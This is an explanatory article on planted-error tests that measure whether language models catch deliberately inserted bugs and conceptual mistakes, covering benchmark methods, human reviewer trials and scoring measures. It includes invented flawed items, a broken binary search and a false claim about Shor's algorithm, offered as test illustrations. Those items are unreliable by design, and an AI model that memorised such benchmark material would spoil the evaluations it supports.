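# Planted-error tests of language models: detecting wrong code and wrong technical explanations, and what the detection rates show about specialised knowledge

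## What a planted-error test is

A planted-error test measures whether a language model can tell a correct answer from one that somebody has made wrong on purpose. The material is usually technical, such as a short program or an explanation of how an algorithm works. A researcher changes one thing in it, gives it to the model and records whether the model objects. Such tests help to estimate how far people can rely on models as reviewers. They also bear on the more contested question of what a model knows about a specialised field. Whether a low score shows ignorance of the field depends a good deal on how the test works.

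The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect answers that are correct. They may come from textbooks or experts, or from a model whose work somebody has verified.
2. Rewrite a share of them so that each contains a mistake. This is the *planted error*: because the tester put it there, the tester knows where it is and what is wrong. A *natural error*, by contrast, is one that a person or a model made without anyone asking for it.
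3. Mix the altered answers with others that remain correct, the *clean controls*.
4. Give each answer to the model under test, the *checker*, and ask whether it is wrong.

The main result is the *detection rate*, the share of planted errors that the checker flags. This rate means little on its own, because a checker that called every answer wrong would catch every planted error. Testers therefore also report the *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean controls that the checker flags. A common summary is *Youden's J*, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 0 when the checker flags planted errors and clean controls at the same rate, and 1 when it flags every planted error and no clean controls.

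*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which examines whether models notice tampering with their own output, records their unprompted reactions instead of asking yes-or-no questions. It cites an earlier finding that models lean towards "yes" when asked whether they detected something. A tester who does ask directly needs clean controls, with no planted errors, to measure how often a model reports an error that isn't there.

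An altered answer is not only wrong but partly rewritten, so a checker that distinguishes it from an untouched control might be reacting to the rewriting. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark on research proposals, accounts for this with a second kind of control. For each of 20 cases, on each of three dimensions, it pairs a version containing a subtle defect with a "sham" version, which rewords the same passage in a matching style without adding a fault. A model acting as judge compares each version with the clean original, in both orders. The score is how often the judge prefers the original to the defective version, minus how often it prefers the original to the sham. The judge called all 40 sham comparisons on each dimension a tie, so rewording alone did not affect its verdicts.

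### Two invented items

Neither of the following items comes from a real test. They are illustrations of what a checker might see.

Suppose the question asks for a Python function that finds the position of a value in a sorted list and returns -1 if the value is absent. A correct answer is a binary search, which looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats:

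```python
def find(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low <= high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if items[middle] == target:
            return middle
        if items[middle] < target:
            low = middle + 1
        else:
            high = middle - 1
    return -1
```

To plant an error, the tester changes `low <= high` in the third line to `low < high`. The loop now stops when one candidate remains, without checking it. In a list of three different values, the altered function finds the middle one and reports the other two as missing. It raises no error, and a test that searched only for the middle value would pass.

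The other item is an explanation of Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. The correct version might read:

> Shor's algorithm factors large integers efficiently on a quantum computer. It turns factoring into finding the period of a function, which the quantum Fourier transform makes fast. Factoring is in NP, but the speed-up is not known to extend to NP-complete problems.

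The tester replaces the last sentence with this one:

> Because factoring belongs to the class NP, the same speed-up extends to all NP-complete problems.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, and specialists generally doubt it. The altered sentence therefore has the implication backwards, since a fast method for an NP-complete problem would give a fast method for factoring, but a fast method for factoring is not known to give one for NP-complete problems.

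The change in the Python function is a *slip*, a local mistake like a changed digit or a flipped sign. Anyone who can read the code can find it by tracing the function on a three-item list. The claim about Shor's algorithm is a *conceptual error*, a misstated rule, criterion, formula or method, and catching it takes knowledge of the field. A reader who does not know what NP-completeness means can reread the paragraph many times without noticing the error. The false sentence's *surface fluency*, meaning how polished, confident and well formed it reads regardless of whether it is correct, does not help the reader find the error. If anything, the false sentence reads more smoothly than the true one because it offers a reason.

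Suppose a checker says the altered Python function is wrong because it crashes on an empty list, when in fact it correctly returns -1. The function does contain an error, but the checker's reason is false. Some tests count this as a detection. Others require *localisation*, which means the checker must also identify where the error is. The same model can get noticeably different scores under the two rules.

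### Why test checking as well as answering

Most tests of language models ask a question and mark the answer. A model that can explain Shor's algorithm correctly may not notice when somebody else explains it wrongly, and a planted-error test checks whether it does.

Planted-error tests also save labour. If a tester asks a hundred open questions about quantum computing, an expert must read a hundred replies for every model tested. In a planted-error test, the expert works mostly at the start, making the items and confirming that the altered ones are wrong and the others right. The tester can then compare each verdict with the known answer. If the test requires localisation, someone still has to match the checker's explanation to the recorded mistake, but this is much easier than judging a free-form answer from scratch.

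The main reason, though, is that people use models for this work. Programmers ask them to review code, researchers ask them to look over drafts, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models. A reviewer that misses a false claim has failed at any of these jobs, even if it writes excellent answers itself. How useful a given detection rate is in practice depends on the *base rate*, the share of answers that are wrong where people use the checker. A test may contain as many altered answers as clean ones, but errors are much rarer in a mature code base, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the checker flags there.

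### Earlier experiments on human reviewers

Planted-error tests are older than language models. Software engineers have long seeded programs with known bugs, and in the 1990s medical journal editors began testing their reviewers with papers that contained deliberate errors.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the *BMJ* (British Medical Journal) had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The study tested whether reviewers detected more weaknesses when they did not know the authors' names, or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made any difference. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Richard Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review*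 that nobody had found more than five and that 16% had found none.

A larger trial at the same journal had similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on 607 reviewers who received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or around 30%. Training helped only a little. An earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), found that the two trained groups detected an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors after training, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group.

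The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Since they were reviewing for a leading medical journal, at least some of those who missed the error must have known why randomisation matters but failed to apply that knowledge.

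The counts also may not show everything reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was an unwitting subject of one *BMJ* experiment. In a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Greenhalgh suggested that many reviewers would have done the same. Smith replied that this was a small technical point and that the journal had run similar studies more than once.

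Both are partly right. A reviewer who has already found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep listing weaknesses, so the averages probably understate what reviewers noticed. But this doesn't easily explain the 16% who reported none. Most of the groups in the 1998 trial also knew they were in a study, which should have made them more thorough, yet they too found about two of the eight weaknesses. A test of language models can avoid much of this problem by planting one error in each answer and requiring the model to judge every answer.

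The *BMJ* trials also had no clean controls. Every reviewer received a manuscript with errors in it, so the results include no false-alarm rate, which would show how often the same people reported faults in a sound paper. An experiment by Emerson and colleagues suggests that this matters, because something other than the errors themselves affected how many errors reviewers found. According to the European Association of Science Editors' digest *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers each assessed one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in the main finding. They detected more errors in the version that found no difference between treatments, and gave higher marks for method to the version with a positive result, although the methods were identical.

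### From human reviewers to models

Planted-error testing moved to language models with OpenAI's work on "critiques", short written comments that point out a flaw in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques, mainly of summaries of short texts, and tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. Human labellers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary, and they listed about 50% more when they could see eight model-written critiques than when they worked without them.

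That result was open to doubt because the labellers might have been accepting bad criticisms that sounded reasonable, and there was no independent record of what was wrong to check them against. So the experiment included summaries whose writers had deliberately built in a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help, with a margin of error of about five points on each figure. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the criticisms were valid, and accepted 71% of those made with assistance and 73% of those made without, so labellers found more flaws without making many more bad criticisms. This experiment tested people assisted by a model rather than a model alone, and the flawed summaries were written from scratch rather than made by editing correct ones. McAleese, Pokorny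 and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, later applied the same method of checking criticisms against a known flaw to code, paying contractors to insert bugs.

Saunders and colleagues also separated three abilities: producing an answer, judging whether an answer has a flaw, and stating the flaw. To compare the last two, they had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own yes-or-no judgement of each answer. The second used its written critiques, with a person (or, on artificial tasks, a program) deciding whether each critique was valid. If the yes-or-no judgements select better answers than the critiques do, the model is responding to flaws that it does not put into words.

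This happened on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so the team suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in their critiques.

They also suggested that the model might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be poor. It would then correctly call a summary flawed without having found a flaw in it. The models in that study are now four years old and the gaps may be a different size in current ones, but the ambiguity remains in any test that records only a yes or a no.

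## How errors are planted and checked

A tester can turn a correct answer into a wrong one by having a person edit it, having a language model rewrite it, or applying a fixed rule. Any of these methods may leave the answer true, make it so plainly wrong that anybody would notice, or add a trace that lets a checker flag the answer without finding the error. Much of the work in building a planted-error test is therefore checking afterwards which errors are usable.

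### Editing by hand

OpenAI's CriticGPT study, from 2024, relied on hand editing. CriticGPT was a model of the GPT-4 family that the company trained to write critiques of code. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors answers that ChatGPT had written, consisting largely of Python code. For each answer, the contractor

1. edited the code to introduce a subtle bug,
2. described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing somebody else's code,
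3. ran a critic model on the altered code and confirmed that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and
4. ranked several critiques of the altered code, noting which of them mentioned the bug.

The third step was meant to keep out easy bugs. The requirement was lenient, since a bug that the critic caught two times out of three still qualified, and the team did not strictly enforce it. Even so, the bugs became noticeably subtler for both the researchers and the models. The team also updated the critic twice during the work, so many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

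The bug description written in the second step made the fourth step easier. A contractor who rates a critique of unaltered code has to work out whether each complaint is justified and whether the critique missed something worse. When contractors had a recorded bug to look for, they agreed more often about which critique was better. CriticGPT learned from these rankings. Versions that McAleese and colleagues trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, according to scores from GPT-4 rather than people. The team suspected that less consistent rankings were the cause.

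To compare the models with people, the team asked contractors from the same pool to review altered answers. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter reports, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They were certain that some people could do better than the models.

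Other contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred the models' critiques of planted bugs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time. However, the models reported more non-existent bugs and trivial problems than the human reviewers did. Models that reported more non-existent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so some of their advantage in catching bugs came from reporting more problems overall.

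The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, but they suggest that the critiques led people to real faults they would otherwise have missed.

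### Rewriting by a model

Collecting the CriticGPT data took several months. Newer tests usually have a language model insert the errors, which is faster and can cover subjects that few contractors know. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 623 papers accepted for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It included only papers that first appeared online after January 2025, so that the models under test were unlikely to have seen the originals in training. A model that remembered the original could find the error by comparing the two versions, without judging the science.

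Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 separately planted errors in these papers. Each model first listed a paper's main claims. For each claim, it then rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported the claim, and explained the changes. Xi and colleagues told the models to make conceptual errors that the paper's authors might have made and that a reader could detect from the text alone. They ruled out typing mistakes and sentences that plainly contradicted the sentences around them.

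One of the altered papers is about reviewers who collude to be assigned each other's submissions. Conferences match reviewers to papers partly by how similar a paper is to the reviewer's own work, and reviewers can also bid for papers they want. In the original formula, a bid doubles the matching score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1. For a pair with a typical similarity of 0.52, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula, but only to 0.36 under the altered one. The altered formula looks reasonable, but such a small bonus could hardly give colluders the success that the paper reports. A checker could catch the error by working this out, or by knowing the real formula, which a large conference had used. Grok 4 pointed to the right passage with its sixth guess, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a checker, failed to find the error.

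Xi and colleagues put the errors through a series of filters, which kept most of them out of the benchmark. The table gives the number left after each stage.

| Stage | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| The model confirms that the error is valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| The model judges that it is not too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| The passage to be replaced exists in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
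| The model fails to find the error in the altered paper | 1,560 | 632 |
| The altered paper compiles | 1,287 | 468 |
| One error kept per paper | 448 | 265 |

This left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Xi and colleagues then asked five models to list up to ten suspect passages in each paper, the most serious first. GPT 5 did best. Its first guess was right 9.0% of the time, its first three included the error 19.2% of the time, and its full list included it 39.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with ten guesses, at 19.8%.

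These models are now more than a year old, and their scores were low partly because of the filters. When GPT 5 searched for the errors it had planted, it found 726 of 1,358 (53%), and Xi and colleagues discarded those. That search was also somewhat easier than the later test, because the model had been told that one of the paper's claims was broken. The 39.1% therefore applies to errors that a strong model had already missed once, and does not estimate how many planted errors GPT 5 would catch in general.

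Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, made much smaller edits. They used short proposals for machine-learning experiments, which a model had reconstructed from published papers. The model first used a structured list of facts about the experiment to plan a flaw in the method, then edited the proposal. They separated the two steps to keep the edit from changing the style as well as the method. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of it, or about 20 words. The most common flaw is a confounded comparison, in which the altered experiment varies a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which one caused the result.

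In this test the checker sees the original and the altered proposal together and chooses the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it chooses the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

Models can also plant bugs in code. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI each add exactly one bug to programs from a programming competition. The models had to choose the bug from a fixed list of types, such as loop or condition errors, and could not add comments or change the formatting.

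### Changing code by rule

A tool can plant errors in code without a human or a language model to edit it. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) describes mutation testing, an established technique in which a tool makes many versions of a program, each with one small change, and runs the program's tests on each version to see whether any test fails. The technique relies on the assumption that most faulty programs are nearly correct, so tests that detect many small changes should also detect many real bugs. To test a language model the same way, a tester gives it the changed program instead of running the tests.

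The rules for changing the code are called mutation operators. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, used four:

- replace an arithmetic operator, for example `a + b` with `a - b`
- replace a value, for example `10` with `9`
- replace a comparison, for example `a < b` with `a >= b`
- delete a statement

The invented binary search bug described earlier, where `<=` became `<`, is a change of comparison. Li and Shin applied the operators to correct solutions, in six languages, to a standard set of programming exercises. This produced 38,018 altered programs, and they drew 2,400 of them at random. The checker received a description of what each program should do and classified the code as matching it or not. They count an altered program only if the checker has already accepted the original, because a checker that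 rejects both versions has not detected the error.

GPT-4 caught 90.3% of the changed arithmetic operators and 81.5% of the changed comparisons. The older GPT-3.5 caught 51.3% of the deleted statements but only 20.7% of the changed values. Both models are out of date, but the spread in GPT-3.5's results shows how much an overall score can depend on the mix of error types the tester chooses.

Rules can produce thousands of errors with little effort, and the errors don't reflect any model's tendencies. But nearly all of them are slips. No simple rule would turn a correct account of Shor's algorithm into one based on a misunderstanding of NP-completeness.

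Some changes also have no effect. In the binary search, replacing `items[middle] < target` with `items[middle] <= target` leaves the function's behaviour unchanged, because the function has already returned if the two values are equal. Programmers call such a version an equivalent mutant, and a checker that accepts it is right. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, though choosing mutation operators carefully makes them rarer.

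Having a model write the mutants does not remove this problem. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) compared model-written mutants with rule-based ones, using 851 real bugs in Java programs. The model-written mutants were more varied and behaved more like the real bugs. But the share that failed to compile was about 33 percentage points higher, the share of duplicates was 9 points higher, and the share of equivalent mutants was 4 points higher.

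### Are the errors real?

The tester can often confirm that altered code is wrong by running it. If the altered version fails a test that the original passes, it is wrong. If it passes every test, it may be an equivalent mutant, which behaves the same as the original, or the tests may not cover the case that matters. Granger and colleagues' automatic check covered only whether a program was well formed and compiled, so some of their 8,808 altered programs may work as well as the originals.

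Nobody can run an explanation, so testers of prose rely on readers, who may be models or people. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used both. They planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and computational complexity. One model wrote the errors, and a model from a different company then answered four questions about each:

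1. Is the altered passage well formed when read by itself?
2. Does the paper, or the passage itself, contain something definite to judge the change against?
3. Does the change conflict with that evidence?
4. Does the change look like a typing mistake, or make no difference to the meaning?

Only errors with the answers yes, yes, yes and no were kept. One of the researchers then examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand, ten of each type. Of these, 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. The valid errors were nine reasoning errors, nine errors in experimental design or analysis, eight small changes to formulas and seven false claims.

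The faulty items had two main causes. In some formulas, the software had replaced only part of a number, which could leave a garbled expression such as 5 × 10⁻¹²10⁻⁶. In other items, the paper neither supported the altered claim nor showed it to be false.

The audit covered only 40 items, so the true share of valid errors could easily be ten points higher or lower than the 82.5% it found. But if 17.5% of the planted errors are not clearly errors, a checker that never made a mistake might score no more than 82.5%. The best system in the study detected 71.6%, about 11 points below that ceiling.

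Xi and colleagues did a similar audit of *FLAWS*. People judged 53 of 59 errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro to be valid, and 57 of 59 planted by GPT 5. In most of the rest, the model had restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

The audit of *Tampered ML* went further, because Ebadian and colleagues compared its results with how the models had done. They recruited people with graduate training in machine learning, who first chose between the two proposals without knowing which was the original. These validators then saw the intended flaw and ruled on whether it was real and serious. The team grouped the 210 reviewed items by how many of three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) had chosen the original in both orders:

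| Models that chose correctly | Items reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 66% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 41 | 93% |

Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid, after adjusting for having reviewed more of the hard items. The items that all three models missed make up 16% of the benchmark but, on these figures, nearly 40% of its faulty items. In most of the rejected cases, the validator agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version was a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

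When every strong model misses a planted error, there is a fair chance that the planted change isn't actually an error. Testers like to discard easy items so that a benchmark stays useful as models improve, but each round of discarding raises the share of faulty items among those that remain. Experts most need to check the items that models miss. Ebadian and colleagues deliberately reviewed more of these, but even they had only one person look at each item.

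### Are they subtle, and free of giveaways?

Most of the tests so far measure an error's subtlety by whether a model misses it, as the CriticGPT study does with its critic and *FLAWS* does with its search stage. The measure therefore depends on which model was used and when. A tester can instead grade errors by subtlety, as *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* does, or control how much of the answer is wrong.

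Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"). They started from correct answers to general-knowledge questions and had a model write five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to an answer with many false details. To compare the model with a person, they had a human expert do the same for 20 questions and asked two evaluators to compare the results without knowing which was which. Of the 80 pairs of altered answers, 82.5% were ties. This is only moderate support for using a model, because the two evaluators' individual choices agreed little more often than chance.

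In one of their own examples, a reader who knows nothing about American history can see that something is wrong. The correct answer says that Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, having voted for independence two days earlier, on July 2. The mildest altered version changes the adoption date to August 5 but still says that Congress voted "two days earlier, on July 2", which contradicts the new date.

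Avoiding this kind of giveaway makes it harder to confirm that an error is real. Nguyen and colleagues kept an error only if it conflicted with definite evidence, which often came from elsewhere in the same paper, and Xi and colleagues required errors to be detectable from the text alone. Both rules help establish that an error is real, but they may also let a careful reader with little knowledge of the field catch it by comparing passages. A test of specialised knowledge would need errors that leave the text consistent with itself, and only an expert or an outside source can confirm such errors.

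Editing can also give away a planted error, because the altered passage may be longer than its neighbours or written in a slightly different style. McAleese and colleagues looked for such traces by training classifiers to predict whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did gradually better. If the contractors had left a crude trace, such as a habit of naming variables in a certain way, a small classifier should have been able to learn it. The larger classifiers' success is harder to interpret, because they may have been detecting the bugs themselves rather than traces of editing.

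The location of the errors can also be a clue. Nguyen and colleagues found that their model altered 44% of the longest equations available to it and 22% of the shortest, so a checker that concentrated on long equations would have a small advantage. The effect on the whole test was limited because the model altered every available passage in 43% of its runs.

A more direct safeguard is to reword the clean controls as well, as *What Proves You Wrong* does in its "sham" versions. In Gharsallah and colleagues' test, the correct version is itself a model's paraphrase, so a checker cannot separate right from wrong by detecting whether a model wrote the text. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) uses one set of altered papers in which a model damaged the logic of the research, and another in which the edits changed only features such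 as formatting and language.

Reworded controls are most informative alongside untouched ones. Suppose a checker flags 60% of the altered answers, 25% of the reworded controls and 10% of the untouched ones. Rewording alone then raises the flag rate by 15 points, and the errors raise it by another 35. A tester with only the untouched controls would attribute all 50 points to the errors. For this comparison to work, the model that adds the errors should also reword the controls, under the same instructions except the one to add an error.

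### What share is altered, and what the checker knows

If a checker judges each answer separately and knows nothing about the rest of the test, its detection rate and false-alarm rate will be about the same whether half of the answers are wrong or one in twenty. However, the share of its flags that are false alarms will be higher when fewer answers are wrong.

If a checker detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, the share of its flags that are right depends on how many answers are wrong. When 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 400 justified flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are right. When only 50 are wrong, it raises 40 justified flags and 95 false ones, so 30% are right.

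A checker's verdicts may change if it is told, or can infer, that some answers are wrong. It may then flag doubtful cases that it would otherwise let pass. This raises the detection rate, but it can also raise the false-alarm rate, without making the checker any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Li and Shin added one worked example to the instructions for GPT-3.5. It showed a program with one changed operator and the verdict that the program did not match its description. The average detection rate rose from 33% to 85%. The example may have taught the model that such a small mismatch counts, or it may have made the model more likely to call any program wrong. Li and Shin did not report how often GPT-3.5 rejected correct programs after seeing the example, so their figures fit either explanation.

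*Tampered ML* is better protected against this problem because the checker has to choose between two designs and gains nothing by criticising both. The usual question was simply which design was sounder. For 896 hard items, Ebadian and colleagues told the models that one of the two contained a flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better, and they improved further when they were also told what kind of flaw to look for.

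The team chose items that at least one of three models, including these two, had got wrong, which may account for some of this gain. Models' answers vary between attempts, so they would probably do better on a second attempt at items they had just failed, even with no hint. But that would not explain why naming the kind of flaw helped more than saying only that there was one.

Showing two versions side by side helps the checker, because the differences between them point to the altered passage. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal separately, from 0 to 100, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in single side-by-side comparisons. Claude Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Separate scoring is closer to ordinary draft review, where people usually have no correct version to show the model.

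## How detection is scored

Every verdict in a planted-error test falls into one of four cells:

| | Checker flags the answer | Checker passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a planted error | Caught | Missed |
| Clean control | False alarm | Correctly passed |

The usual scores all come from the counts in these cells.

- **Detection rate**: *H* = caught ÷ (caught + missed).
- **False-alarm rate**: *F* = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed).
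- **Accuracy** = (caught + correctly passed) ÷ all answers. This is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- **Youden's J**: *J* = *H* − *F*.

Unlike *H* and *F*, accuracy mixes the two rows of the table, so it depends on how many answers the tester altered.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 answers and the tester has altered 40 of them. A checker that approves every answer is right about the 160 clean controls, so its accuracy is 80%. But it flags nothing, so *H*, *F* and *J* are all 0.

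A second checker catches 24 of the 40 planted errors and wrongly flags 16 of the 160 clean controls, so *H* = 0.6, *F* = 0.1 and *J* = 0.5. But its accuracy is 168 out of 200, or 84%, which is only four percentage points higher than that of a checker that flags nothing.

Accuracy can even rank two checkers in the wrong order. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two checkers on a set in which 8.3% of the items are violations. The first catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the other items, while the second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second has a higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but a lower *J* (0.49 against 0.61). The paper recommends reporting balanced accuracy, the average of *H* and 1 − *F*, which equals (*J* + 1) ÷ 2 and so always ranks checkers in the same order as *J*.

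A good *J* does not guarantee useful alarms, however, because false alarms make up more of the total where errors are rarer. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong,

share of alarms that are right = *pH* ÷ [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

In the 200-answer test, 24 of the second checker's 40 alarms are right, or 60%. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the formula shows that about 6% of its alarms would be right, and *F* would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6% for half of them to be right. Real models can have the same problem. Nusrat (2026) estimates in *MedPhysBench* that if 1% of medical-physics calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from seven weaker models would point to a real error.

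### Telling answers apart and being ready to flag

A checker can raise its detection rate just by flagging more answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates this from a real improvement. The theory assumes that each answer produces some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the checker flags the answer if the evidence passes a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for altered answers and another, with a lower average, for clean controls.

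The theory has two measures, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the checker cannot tell altered answers from clean ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive if the checker tends not to flag answers and negative if it flags them readily.

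For the second checker, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.5 and *c* about 0.5. Suppose a new instruction makes the checker more willing to flag, so that it now catches 32 of the 40 planted errors but wrongly flags 39 of the 160 clean controls.

| Checker | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *J* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | undefined | undefined |
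| Second checker | 0.60 | 0.10 | 84% | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second checker, readier to flag | 0.80 | 0.24 | 76.5% | 0.56 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

The checker's accuracy has fallen by 7.5 points and its *J* has risen slightly, while *d′* has stayed the same. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the checker's threshold has moved but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed.

The first row has no *d′* because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. To avoid this, testers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model assesses damage to buildings, does this. The correction can mislead when the two groups differ in size. With 40 altered answers and 160 clean ones, it gives the checker that approves everything a *d′* of about 0.5, even though that checker does not distinguish altered answers from clean ones. Using equal numbers of each avoids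 the problem.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used these measures on five models that reviewed restaurant recommendations. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, such as a price limit, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem. The team varied whether the customer reviews named the restaurants they described. They also varied the account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation. Some recommendations had no account, and others had a long one that falsely claimed the assistant had verified everything.

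The models caught at least 98% of the errors regardless of the account, but longer accounts made them reject more correct recommendations. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurants they described, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58, and *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had become more likely to reject recommendations but no worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

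That conclusion depends on using *d′*. By *J*, the models did get worse, from about 0.6 to 0.4. The two measures differ because *H* was close to 1, where a few verdicts can change *z* a lot. The models missed about four of 285 errors with no account and none with the longest account. If they had missed four in both cases, *d′* would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.9. When a checker catches nearly every error, *H* and *F* are safer to use than *d′*.

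The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which neither measure takes into account. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, Chen and colleagues calculated that the models would make 7 misses and 195 false alarms with no account, and no misses but 300 false alarms with a detailed one. The detailed account is worth having only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

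### Models that reject correct code

The wording of the instructions can also move a checker's threshold. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement. There were three prompts:

1. Answer yes or no.
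2. Answer yes or no and explain briefly.
3. Answer yes or no and, if the answer is no, explain why and correct the code.

Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, so their "false positive" is a miss (a buggy program that the model accepted) and their "false negative" is a false alarm (a correct program that it rejected). The table shows their rates for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, converted to *H* and *F*.

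| Model | Verdict only: *H* / *F* | With explanation: *H* / *F* | With explanation and fix: *H* / *F* | *J*, first prompt → third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% / 26% | 100% / 59% | 100% / 73% | 0.71 → 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% / 26% | 99% / 34% | 99% / 36% | 0.71 → 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 26% | 93% / 23% | 95% / 34% | 0.66 → 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93% / 36% | 85% / 31% | 95% / 49% | 0.57 → 0.46 |
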